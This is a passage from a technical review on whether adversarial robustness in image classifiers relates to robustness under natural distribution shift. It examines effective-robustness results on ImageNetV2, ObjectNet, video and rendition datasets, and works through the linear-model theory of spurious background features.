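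Still, several real datasets fit the prediction that a model's clean accuracy determines its accuracy under shift. On two newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, the straight line relating the two accuracies had an R² of 0.995 and 0.997 for 1,060 models. The R² was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years and on the region where each did worst. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lay on the same line as neural networks. Training a model longer or with different settings changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

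Gaussian noise was one of the exceptions. When Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on pictures with equal noise in every direction, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.990 for simulated fog. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, as they had predicted from their theory. So the noise that Ford and colleagues linked to adversarial examples behaves unlike most natural shifts. This fits the view that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are related, while robustness to new photographs is a separate property.

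### 204 models, attacked and shifted

The most direct test is the comparison by Taori and colleagues. Of their 204 ImageNet models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, training on altered images or a changed architecture. Another 30 had far more training data than ImageNet provides. They ran the models in 213 test settings, for a total of about a billion predictions.

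Besides the two L-infinity versions of PGD, they ran two L2 versions with budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. To save computation, they attacked most models on only a tenth of the images. A model's attack score is its average accuracy over the four attacks, which is more lenient than its accuracy under the worst of them. The corruption score averages 38 corruption tests, each at five strengths.

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, clean accuracy was an excellent predictor of shifted accuracy, with r² of 1.00 and 0.95 for the standard models. Hardly any robustness measure moved a model away from the line. For the adversarially trained models, effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 lay between −0.45 and +1.35 points. Some examples, in per cent for the accuracies and points for ρ:

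| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 21.2 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, training on Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 43.9 | +0.21 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.4 | about 60 | +0.53 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L-infinity 8/255 | 47.9 | 47.0 | +1.35 |
| ResNet-50, extra training on Instagram pictures | 81.2 | 21.4 | +1.35 |
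| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 78.3 | 22.5 | +0.27 |
| ResNet-152, training on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 30.6 | +2.09 |

ImageNetV2 has 10,000 pictures, so these accuracies have a sampling error of about half a point, and the smaller values of ρ are hard to distinguish from zero. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised accuracy under attack from 21% to about 60%. It also raised ρ by 1.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by almost 14 points. Training on noise doubled accuracy under attack, as the single-cause view would predict, but raised ρ by only one point.

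By contrast, the ResNet-50 trained with extra Instagram pictures gained about two points of ρ and five points of clean accuracy over the ordinary ResNet-50, but was exactly as easy to attack. This counts against the prediction that models which withstand natural shift will be harder to attack. However, the ResNet-152 trained on more classes improved in both ρ and resistance to attack, so the evidence from extra data is mixed.

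Taori and colleagues then correlated the models' robustness to synthetic changes with their effective robustness to each natural shift. They excluded the standard models because those lie near the line by construction. A Pearson correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to attack | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
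|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames only | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames only | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. Robustness to attack accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. On ObjectNet it accounts for 7%, but the correlation runs in the opposite direction to the one the single-cause view predicts. ρ varies little on ImageNetV2 (from −1.35 to +2.09 across all the models), which leaves little variation for any other measure to correlate with. On ImageNet-A, robustness showed no correlation with either kind of synthetic robustness.

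The result holds for each of the four attacks. Robustness to each one had a correlation with ρ between −0.05 and 0.01 on ImageNetV2, and between −0.23 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. Robustness to some single corruptions correlated much more strongly with ρ. For artificially brightened pictures, the correlation was 0.56 on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened pictures had a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for the ordinary ResNet-50 trained alongside it. A corruption test can therefore identify models that do well on new photographs even though training on that corruption barely improves ρ.

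The extended single-cause view wrongly predicted that adversarial training would bring gains on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. But adversarially trained models do better on neighbouring video frames and ImageNet-R than their standard accuracy would predict, so the finding applies only to some natural shifts.

### One architecture, 48 ways of training

Taori and colleagues' models differ in architecture as well as training, and architecture might affect both kinds of robustness in ways that hide a connection between them. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper removed this complication by comparing 48 ResNet-50 models trained without images from outside ImageNet. The models differ only in how they were trained, with methods including adversarial training at various budgets, augmentation, contrastive learning, and newer training recipes. Gavrikov and Keuper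 used the same image processing and the same computers for every model, because small differences in how software resizes or decompresses an image can affect measured accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that most of their benchmarks rank the models in a similar order. When they excluded the PGD attack and a set of artificially stylised pictures, clean accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the other tests. Accuracy under PGD had no significant correlation with most of the other benchmarks. They cite several earlier works that also suggest that adversarial robustness diverges from other kinds, including a large benchmark study by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023).

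These correlations use accuracies that aren't corrected for clean accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training could be hiding a real benefit for natural shift. Comparing two models with the same clean accuracy would check this, and the published results for the 48 models include a pair that almost match.

One of the two is a ResNet-50 with adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The other is a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, for 100 passes through the data. In contrastive learning, a network first learns without labels to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together, and only its final layer then learns the classes. Nothing in this method is aimed at attackers. Accuracies are in per cent:

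| Test | Adversarial training, 2/255 | MoCo v3, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 37.5 | 37.8 |
| PGD attack, L-infinity 0.5/255 | 65.3 | 24.6 |

On ImageNetV2, the two models' scores differ by 13 images out of 10,000. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 predicts 56.5% and 56.3% from their clean accuracies, and both models score almost exactly what an ordinary model would. Under adversarial attack, their accuracies differ by 41 percentage points. The attack was rather crude, with steps four times as large as the budget, and a better one would probably lower both accuracies, but it is hard to see how it could close a gap this large.

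Other pairs among the 48 show a similar pattern. The model with adversarial training at 0.5/255 has 73.7% clean accuracy, 61.4% on ImageNetV2 and 65.1% under attack. A model trained on pictures with simulated lens faults has 74.2% clean accuracy, 62.0% on ImageNetV2 and 16.1% under attack. The half-point difference in clean accuracy explains the difference on ImageNetV2, but the attack results differ by 49 points.

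Models with similar accuracy under attack can also differ widely in clean accuracy. Under this mild attack, adversarial training at 8/255 gives 52.6% accuracy, and NoisyMix, which trains on blended and noisy pictures, gives 50.7%. Their clean accuracies are 54.5% and 77.1%, and their ImageNetV2 accuracies are 41.9% and 64.3%. Clean accuracy alone predicts both ImageNetV2 figures to within two points, so someone estimating a model's accuracy on new photographs of this kind could use its clean accuracy and ignore its accuracy under attack.

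ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and the matched models differ on ImageNet-R, where the adversarially trained one scores 39.3% and the other 31.7%. As Gavrikov and Keuper point out, the adversarially trained models in the study all share the same training settings apart from the attacker's norm and budget, so a different style of adversarial training might give different results.

### What does help with new photographs

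If the two properties are separate, they should respond to different methods. Adversarial training is the effective method against attacks. For natural shift, Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data helped on several test sets, and the gains were small. The best network of the time, EfficientNet-L2 with NoisyStudent, was trained on 300 million extra pictures. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, compared with the 8.6-point drop expected from the line. More data did not guarantee a gain, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures had a ρ of −0.23.

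To test whether the number of pictures matters in itself, they trained networks on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of ImageNet. Accuracy fell with each cut, but every network stayed on the line. Cutting the 1,000 classes to 500, 250 or 125 had no effect on ρ either. Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training pictures.

So more pictures from the same source make a classifier better in general, but no more robust to the shift than its clean accuracy implies. Extra robustness seems to depend on pictures from other sources. The theory of random shifts suggests that this is because outside data may contain information about the direction Δ in which the test data will differ, in which case the classifier is no longer independent of the shift. Whether outside data helps depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that starting from a network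 trained on ImageNet changed the trend for photographs from wildlife cameras but not for satellite images. They conjecture that ImageNet teaches a network to cope with different viewpoints, which is of little use for satellite images because they are always taken from directly overhead. Taori and colleagues suggest another explanation for their own result, which is that extra data might begin to help only when the dataset is larger than ImageNet.

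Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, independently reached a similar conclusion about data. They evaluated 39 models and trained networks of two sizes on between 1 million and 13 million images. For the larger network, moving from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training cut errors by 20 to 30% on most of the shifted test sets. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network cut errors by 5 to 20%. These figures are not corrected for clean accuracy, but the team also reported that scale improved accuracy on ImageNet itself only marginally. However, Sanyal and colleagues showed that more data does not always help, because scaling up can increase errors on shifted data when models memorise noisy training data.

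Djolonga and colleagues built a test set called SI-Score to see what the networks had learned from the larger datasets. They cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 plain backgrounds, varying the object's size, position or rotation one at a time. With more training data, accuracy became more even across sizes, positions and rotations, and the larger network improved more. Accuracy improved most on small objects, which covered a tenth to a fifth of the picture.

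Moving an object from the centre of a picture to its edge greatly changes a large share of the pixel values, far exceeding any perturbation budget used in adversarial training. A network can learn to ignore such movements without becoming less sensitive to tiny coordinated changes. The reverse is also possible, and models A and B differ in much the same way.

Some of the accuracy lost on new photographs comes simply from a change in how large objects appear. Networks usually train on random crops, which make objects look larger than they do at test time. Djolonga and colleagues found that testing at a better-chosen resolution significantly improved most models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and that brief extra training at that resolution often improved it further. Changing the resolution rarely helped on ImageNet-C. Errors caused by apparent object size have no obvious connection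 with adversarial examples.

This study supports only the part of the argument about data. It tested no attacks and describes resistance to them as a "related, but distinct problem".

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Specialists now often treat the two as separate requirements. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025), a survey of large pretrained vision models, lists shifted data, noisy or distorted inputs, and attacks as three things a network must withstand, each with its own defences. This way of organising the survey shows how far the field has moved from hoping for a single solution, though it is not evidence that the properties are independent.

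Newer robust models allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The adversarially trained networks that Taori and colleagues tested had lost so much clean accuracy that few ordinary models were as inaccurate. Bunzel found that the most recent robust models are closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy than the early ones were, though the gap is still substantial. Bunzel's comparison covers clean accuracy and attacks but not new photographs.

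*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also studied *RobustBench* models. It examined four ImageNet models closely and 17 more for comparison, all built to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. A classifier could resist such changes and still draw its category boundaries in very different places from people. This is relevant to natural shift because a person's idea of a chair also covers chairs in unusual positions and drawings of chairs. If adversarial training gave networks human-like categories, we would expect it to help with such pictures too. The support is indirect, however, because the paper compared the models with human judgments and did not measure their accuracy on a shifted test set. The 17 additional models also differ in their training data and methods, so we cannot tell what causes the differences between them.

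*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports more mixed results. It compares models' accuracy under attack, at three attack budgets, with their scores on many other benchmarks, some of which measure how closely a model's responses match those of brains or human subjects. The average of these human-likeness scores was only weakly correlated with accuracy under attack. But a few individual benchmarks were strongly correlated with it, including one that uses pictures combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock.

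An average over many tests can therefore hide a strong relationship with one of them. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their near-zero correlation for an average of many synthetic changes does not rule out that a particular change predicts accuracy on a particular natural shift. The shape-and-texture result suggests looking for such a relationship in sketches and paintings, because they also keep an object's shape while removing its usual texture.

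## The view that adversarial training makes natural shift worse

Adversarial training could make a model less robust to natural shift, whereas it should have no effect if the two kinds of robustness are merely separate. In the example of models A and B from the previous section, training for accuracy under the L-infinity attack would favour model A, which relies only on the background and so fails once the background stops matching the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that real networks show a similar effect.

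### A linear model with core and spurious features

Their theory is about a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class. The input X is a list of normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Some are core features, which determine the answer Y. The others are spurious: they correlate with the core features but have no influence of their own on Y. In symbols,

Y = θ\*·X + W

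where θ\* holds the true weights, which are zero for every spurious feature, and W is noise with standard deviation σ_w. A model with weights θ predicts θ·X. Its adversarial loss is the average squared error after the worst permitted change:

L(θ) = average of { max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (Y − θ·(X + δ))² }

Let R = Y − θ·X be the model's error without an attack. A change δ moves the prediction by θ·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits this movement to ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with subscript q is the dual of the attacker's norm. The attacker can always reach the limit, and can choose the direction that makes the existing error larger, so the worst squared error is (|R| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Multiplying this out and averaging gives

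L = average(R²) + 2ε‖θ‖_q · average(|R|) + ε²‖θ‖_q²

R follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ\*) + σ_w². For such a variable the average of |R| is c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Completing the square then gives the theorem:

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², where c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36

With ε = 0 this is σ², and the best weights are the true ones, which put nothing on the spurious features. An attack adds a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, which can make it better to move some weight onto a spurious feature.

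Take one core and one spurious feature of equal size. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or divide it equally, (1/2, 1/2). If the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of 1/6 has the same effect on the prediction as 1/2 had before. The size of the weights in the dual norm is:

| Attack | What the dual norm measures | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/6), spurious feature three times as large |
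|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| L-infinity | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

An attacker with an L1 or L2 budget has to divide it between the two features, so the output of a model that uses both is harder to change. An L-infinity budget applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change both by the full amount. Splitting the model's weight between them then doesn't make it more robust, unless the spurious feature is so large that the same change is small by comparison.

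To see whether the smaller penalty outweighs the loss of accuracy, suppose that the core feature has variance 1, the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and σ_w is 0.1. Without an attack, the core-only model has a loss of 0.01 and the divided model has a loss of 0.06. With a budget of 0.5, the core-only model's loss is 0.34 under all three attacks, while the divided model's is 0.22 under L1, 0.32 under L2 and 0.51 under L-infinity. If the spurious feature is three times as large, the divided model's loss under L-infinity is 0.30. If the correlation then disappears and there is no attack, the core-only model's loss is still 0.01, but the divided model's rises from 0.06 to 0.51.

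For two features, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows exactly when the best model uses the spurious one. Let it be k times as large as the core feature, with a correlation of r between them. Against L1 and L2 attacks, any positive correlation is enough, however small the budget. Against L-infinity attacks, the best model uses the spurious feature only if k·r is greater than 1. (This assumes that the budget is not so large that the best model ignores its input altogether.)

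Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss numerically for two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weight grew with the attack budget. With L1 attacks and a larger set of features, this share levelled off at the fraction of all features that were spurious, so with 4 core features out of 10 it would reach 60%. Under L-infinity attacks, the spurious features received weight only after their scale was raised. Moayeri and colleagues also adversarially trained models with and without access to the spurious features, then randomly altered how those features related to the core ones. This consistently degraded the models with access more.

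The set-up favours the paper's conclusion because ordinary training in this model finds the true weights and ignores the spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them. But ordinary image networks already use backgrounds, and the theorem does not establish whether adversarial training makes them do so more or less. The theorem also assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for an object and its background but less so for an object and its colour.

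### Backgrounds in real networks

To test the theory, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 publicly available adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. Five networks of each architecture were trained with L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5, and the other five with L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared each network with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture.

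ImageNet-9 groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and puts the objects on new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture chosen at random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions, and it measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks with L2 adversarial training had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten with L-infinity training did. The ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

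Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures of land birds and water birds. The bird appears on its usual background in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on the training pictures. Adversarially trained networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary network in all ten cases with L2 training and in six of ten with L-infinity training.

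The evidence for L2 training is therefore quite strong and fits the theory. Counts of five and six out of ten are about what we would expect if L-infinity training had no effect on reliance on backgrounds. Tests that added noise to either the object or the background gave similar results. L2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object on both a 10-class dataset and a 1,000-class dataset, while L-infinity training did so only on the 10-class one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are a weaker signal among 1,000 classes, since a small change can make a background fit some other class. In a larger architecture, L-infinity training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds, which they say their theory does not explain.

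Differences in clean accuracy complicate all these comparisons. The ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 5 has a clean accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A network that is worse at recognising birds, for whatever reason, may rely more on the water behind them. A fairer test would compare, say, the ResNet-50 with L-infinity training at 2/255 (69.1%) with the ordinary ResNet-18 (69.8%). As Moayeri and colleagues mention, though, a less accurate network also has less accuracy to lose, which could make its gap in percentage points look too small.

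They also ran the reverse experiment to test whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained networks on them with standard training. The test pictures had the same tints. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, with accuracy under attack rising by up to four times as much. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, or about 64 of its 255 steps, so an attacker with a usual budget could not remove it.

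The result fits poorly with the view that spurious features in general cause adversarial examples. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described are patterns that a tiny change can reverse, whereas a tint or a lake is too large for a tiny change to hide. A network that stops using fragile features must rely on something else, which could be the background as easily as the shape of the object. Still, an artificial tint is a very easy spurious feature for a network to use, because it is large, uniform and almost perfectly reliable.

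However, an experiment by Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, shows that removing the background need not make a network easier to attack. A real background is also a place where the attacker can add changes. Borji trained three ResNet-18s to recognise ten kinds of object: one on whole pictures, one on pictures cropped to the object, and one on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. The third was the hardest to attack, both with PGD and with a simpler one-step attack. It was also the most accurate, at 80.3% compared with 66.9% for whole pictures, so some of its advantage under attack may just reflect higher accuracy, and the test set had only 300 pictures.

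The kind of change used in training may matter as well. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained networks on altered pictures labeled with the alteration's target class, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. On Waterbirds, several kinds of alteration produced networks that relied heavily on backgrounds. Alterations designed to make the picture a plausible example of the target class reduced this reliance, and raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background 12% above that of ordinary training. This was not adversarial training, which keeps the correct labels, but it suggests that whether training on perturbed pictures makes networks rely on backgrounds depends on what the perturbations look like.

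### Does the harm show up on ObjectNet?

None of these tests measures accuracy on new, unaltered photographs, so Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet and compared the results with those on ImageNet-C. Corruptions such as blur affect the object and the background alike, so each class still appears with its usual background. ObjectNet breaks that correlation by putting household objects in unusual places. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy on the shifted pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio for ImageNet-C was roughly the same for all the networks, while the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

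Dividing shifted accuracy by clean accuracy does not remove the influence of clean accuracy. If ordinary models follow a straight line on the logit scale, the less accurate ones will normally have lower ratios too. Suppose the line has a slope of 1, and an ordinary model with 76% clean accuracy scores 34% on the shifted pictures, a ratio of 0.45. On the same line, an ordinary model with 56% clean accuracy would score 17%, a ratio of 0.31. An adversarially trained network's ratio could therefore fall by almost a third with no change in effective robustness.

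The figures that Taori and colleagues published for corrupted pictures show how far the ratio varies among ordinary models:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.3 | 47.8 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 69.8 | 35.0 | 0.50 |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 56.5 | 21.6 | 0.38 |
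| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L2 budget 3 | 57.9 | 31.8 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L-infinity 8/255 | 47.9 | 23.9 | 0.50 |

The ResNet-50 with L2 training has the same ratio as the ordinary ResNet-50. AlexNet has almost the same clean accuracy as the L2-trained network but is ten points worse on corrupted pictures. AlexNet is a much older design, so it isn't a perfect match, but evidently we shouldn't expect a network that has simply become less accurate to keep the same ratio. The constant ratio on corruptions therefore probably means that adversarial training helped, and the lower ratio on ObjectNet might mean that it made no difference there. The two test sets would still give different results, but the difference could be between a gain on corruptions and no change on ObjectNet, whereas Moayeri and colleagues saw no change on corruptions and a loss on ObjectNet.

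Some sign of harm remains on the logit scale. Taori and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between robustness to attack and effective robustness on ObjectNet, which is the sign Moayeri and colleagues would predict. But part of this correlation may have nothing to do with adversarial training. The calculation included models trained on large amounts of extra data, and several of those do well on new photographs but are as easy to attack as ordinary models, which alone would push the correlation below zero. Calculating ρ on ObjectNet for the 20 networks, with ordinary models of similar accuracy as the baseline, would be a much better test.

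ObjectNet changes how the objects themselves look, for example by showing chairs upside down or from above, although Moayeri and colleagues treat it as a shift in spurious features only. Borji drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 ObjectNet pictures and found other differences from ImageNet. Many pictures contain more than one object, hands partly cover some objects, and a few labels are wrong. Cropping the pictures to the labelled object improved accuracy by about 20 to 30%. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping removes a misleading background, but it also removes other objects that the network might have named instead, and makes the labelled one larger. So even a well-measured drop in accuracy on ObjectNet would not show that backgrounds caused it. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are better evidence on that point, although their pictures are composites.

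### When L-infinity perturbations help

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, from January 2026, starts from a model in which ordinary training already relies on a spurious feature. In its simplest form, each input has a core feature and a spurious feature, both with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The core feature is centred on μ₁ or −μ₁, depending on the label. The spurious feature is centred on μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of its centre matches the label in a share ζ of the training data, so ζ measures the strength of the bias. A feature's separability is how easy it is to tell its two groups apart, and it equals m₁ = μ₁² for the core feature and m₂ = μ₂² for the spurious one.

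The best linear classifier for the training data gives the features weights of μ₁ and τμ₂, where τ grows with the bias. Its accuracy is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with a plus sign for inputs whose spurious feature matches the label and a minus sign for the rest. If both separabilities are 1 and ζ is 0.95, τ is about 0.76, and the classifier is right on 92% of the matching inputs and 58% of the others. On a balanced test set, where the spurious feature matches half the time, that averages 75%. A classifier that used only the core feature would get 84% on any mixture. Because ordinary training falls short of this in the first place, perturbed training data could make matters either better or worse.

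Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change with the model at every step, so the paper uses a two-stage surrogate. The first stage fits a classifier to clean data and moves every training input a small step against that classifier. The second stage fits a new classifier to the moved inputs with their correct labels. The paper then compares the two classifiers on clean, balanced test data.

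Adversarial training with either L2 or L-infinity perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced data when the bias is severe and the spurious feature is more separable than the core one. This is consistent with the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues described. L-infinity perturbations can raise accuracy when the bias is moderate, over a wide range of separabilities, or when the bias is severe but the core feature is more separable than the spurious one. L2 perturbations brought no consistent gains in the experiments.

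A rough calculation helps explain this pattern. An L-infinity perturbation subtracts the same amount from the useful signal in each feature. The average signal is μ₁ in the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ in the spurious one, because inputs where the spurious feature points the wrong way cancel some of those where it points the right way. Let μ₁ and μ₂ both be 1 and the perturbation size be 0.01. If the spurious feature matches the label 60% of the time, the perturbation removes 1% of the core signal and 5% of the spurious signal, so the new classifier should rely less on the spurious feature. If it matches 95% of the time and μ₂ is 3, the perturbation removes 1% of the core signal but only 0.4% of the spurious signal, so the classifier should rely on it more. This is close to the condition k·r > 1 for the linear model above, since both depend on the scale of the spurious feature multiplied by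 how reliably it goes with the core one.

It would also explain why the networks with L-infinity training gave mixed results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. Some backgrounds may be large and reliable enough for the training to increase the network's reliance on them, and others may not. So far this is only a guess, because all the paper's experiments use synthetic, normally distributed data with two features and a linear classifier. On that data, standard adversarial training gave the same pattern as the two-stage surrogate, which supports the simplification. But according to the paper, separability is difficult to measure in real pictures, so nobody can yet say which case applies to a given collection of photographs.

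Two features are also too few to represent the many fragile features in a photograph, which adversarial training mainly acts on. If removing those features helps with new photographs, as it should under the single-cause view, that gain might offset the harm from any greater reliance on backgrounds, but neither theory includes it.

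## The view that it depends on the kind of shift

Adversarial training could remove some of a network's weaknesses under natural shift, leave others unchanged and make a few worse, so its effect would vary with the kind of shift. The near-zero correlations on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet would then be compatible with the real gains that adversarially trained models show on neighbouring video frames, artistic renditions and many corruptions.

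### Neighbouring video frames

For the two video sets, Taori and colleagues used accuracy on the anchor frames as the clean accuracy, so ρ measures how well a model keeps predicting the right label from frame to frame. The adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust.

Across all the non-standard models, robustness to attack had a correlation of 0.84 with ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 with ρ on YTBB-Robust. The correlations were only about 0.3 for the anchor frames alone, which test the shift from photographs to video. Both tests use the same videos, so robustness to attack is a much better guide to how consistently a model labels the frames within a video than to how well it performs when the input changes from photographs to video. Taori and colleagues saw the link with consistent labeling mainly among the adversarially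 trained models, so it may not hold for models that became robust in some other way.

Despite their steadier labels, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s got fewer videos right than the plain one, with an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Shifted accuracy is the baseline plus ρ, so τ has two parts:

τ(f′) = [ β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f)) ] + [ ρ(f′) − ρ(f) ]

The first part is the effect of the change in single-frame accuracy, and the second, ρ, is the effect of the change in steadiness. For these ResNet-50 variants, ρ averaged 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust. If the plain ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, the first part must be −12.8 and −4.6 points. The steadiness gained from adversarial training therefore made up for about a third of the loss from worse single-frame accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and for most of a smaller loss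 on YTBB-Robust. Someone who wants correct labels throughout a video would do better with the plain ResNet-50 on footage like ImageNet-Vid-Robust and would notice little difference on footage like YTBB-Robust.

Robustness training does not always make labels steadier. One network in the comparison was trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy fell by 1% on such pictures, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. But between the anchor frames and their neighbours it fell by 18%, nearly as much as the ordinary network's 19%.

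Adversarial training also helped on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, even though these are new pictures rather than small variations on old ones. ResNet-50s trained with L2 and L-infinity budgets both had a ρ of 6.4 points. Training on JPEG-compressed pictures gave a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3, and training on Gaussian noise gave a ρ of 3.6 and a τ of 4.0. YouTube videos are compressed, so perhaps they differ from ImageNet photographs mostly in fine detail, and all these methods make a network rely less on fine detail. But training on greyscale pictures gave a ρ of 6.9, which compression would not explain. The baseline for this test set is also rather noisy (r² = 0.83).

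### Paintings, toys and sketches

The largest gain from adversarial training in the 204-model comparison was on ImageNet-R. A network trained against PGD, with extra layers that filter noise out of its internal signals, had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7. Unlike the ResNet-50s on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it recognised more of the shifted pictures than the network it started from. The extra layers may account for part of the gain. Across the non-standard models, robustness to attack had a correlation of only 0.30 with ρ on ImageNet-R, partly because some networks trained on Instagram pictures did even better without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues did not know how many paintings and toys those pictures included.

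The 48 ResNet-50s in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* allow a cleaner comparison, because the adversarially trained ones differ only in the attack used during training. Accuracies are in per cent, and the budgets are in the L-infinity norm:

| Training budget | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 63.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 | 0.21 |
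| 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 39.4 | 24.7 | 0.37 |
| 1/255 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 24.5 | 0.45 |
| 2/255 | 69.1 | 56.2 | 39.3 | 23.1 | 0.54 |
| 4/255 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 38.9 | 21.9 | 0.62 |
| 8/255 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 18.6 | 0.72 |

At a budget of 1/255, accuracy on renditions rises by almost 5 points while accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls by 4, so testing this network on only one of the two sets would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

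The usual explanation is shape bias, shown in the last column. Ordinary ImageNet networks recognise objects largely by surface texture, such as fur or the pattern of a shell, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Shape bias is the share of a network's correct answers that name the shape when a picture's shape and texture conflict. People average 0.96. Because an attacker can change fine texture within the budget, adversarial training makes texture unreliable, and the network has to depend more on shape. A painting or a plush toy usually keeps an object's shape but loses its texture, so a network that relies on shape should recognise it more often.

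The decline in ImageNet-R accuracy after 1/255, even as shape bias keeps rising, is only weak evidence against this, because clean accuracy falls by 17.5 points between 1/255 and 8/255 and accuracy on renditions by only 6. The network trained at 8/255 is almost as accurate on renditions as the ordinary one but far less accurate on photographs, so its ρ is probably still high. More shape bias could be helping throughout, with the loss of general accuracy eventually outweighing the benefit.

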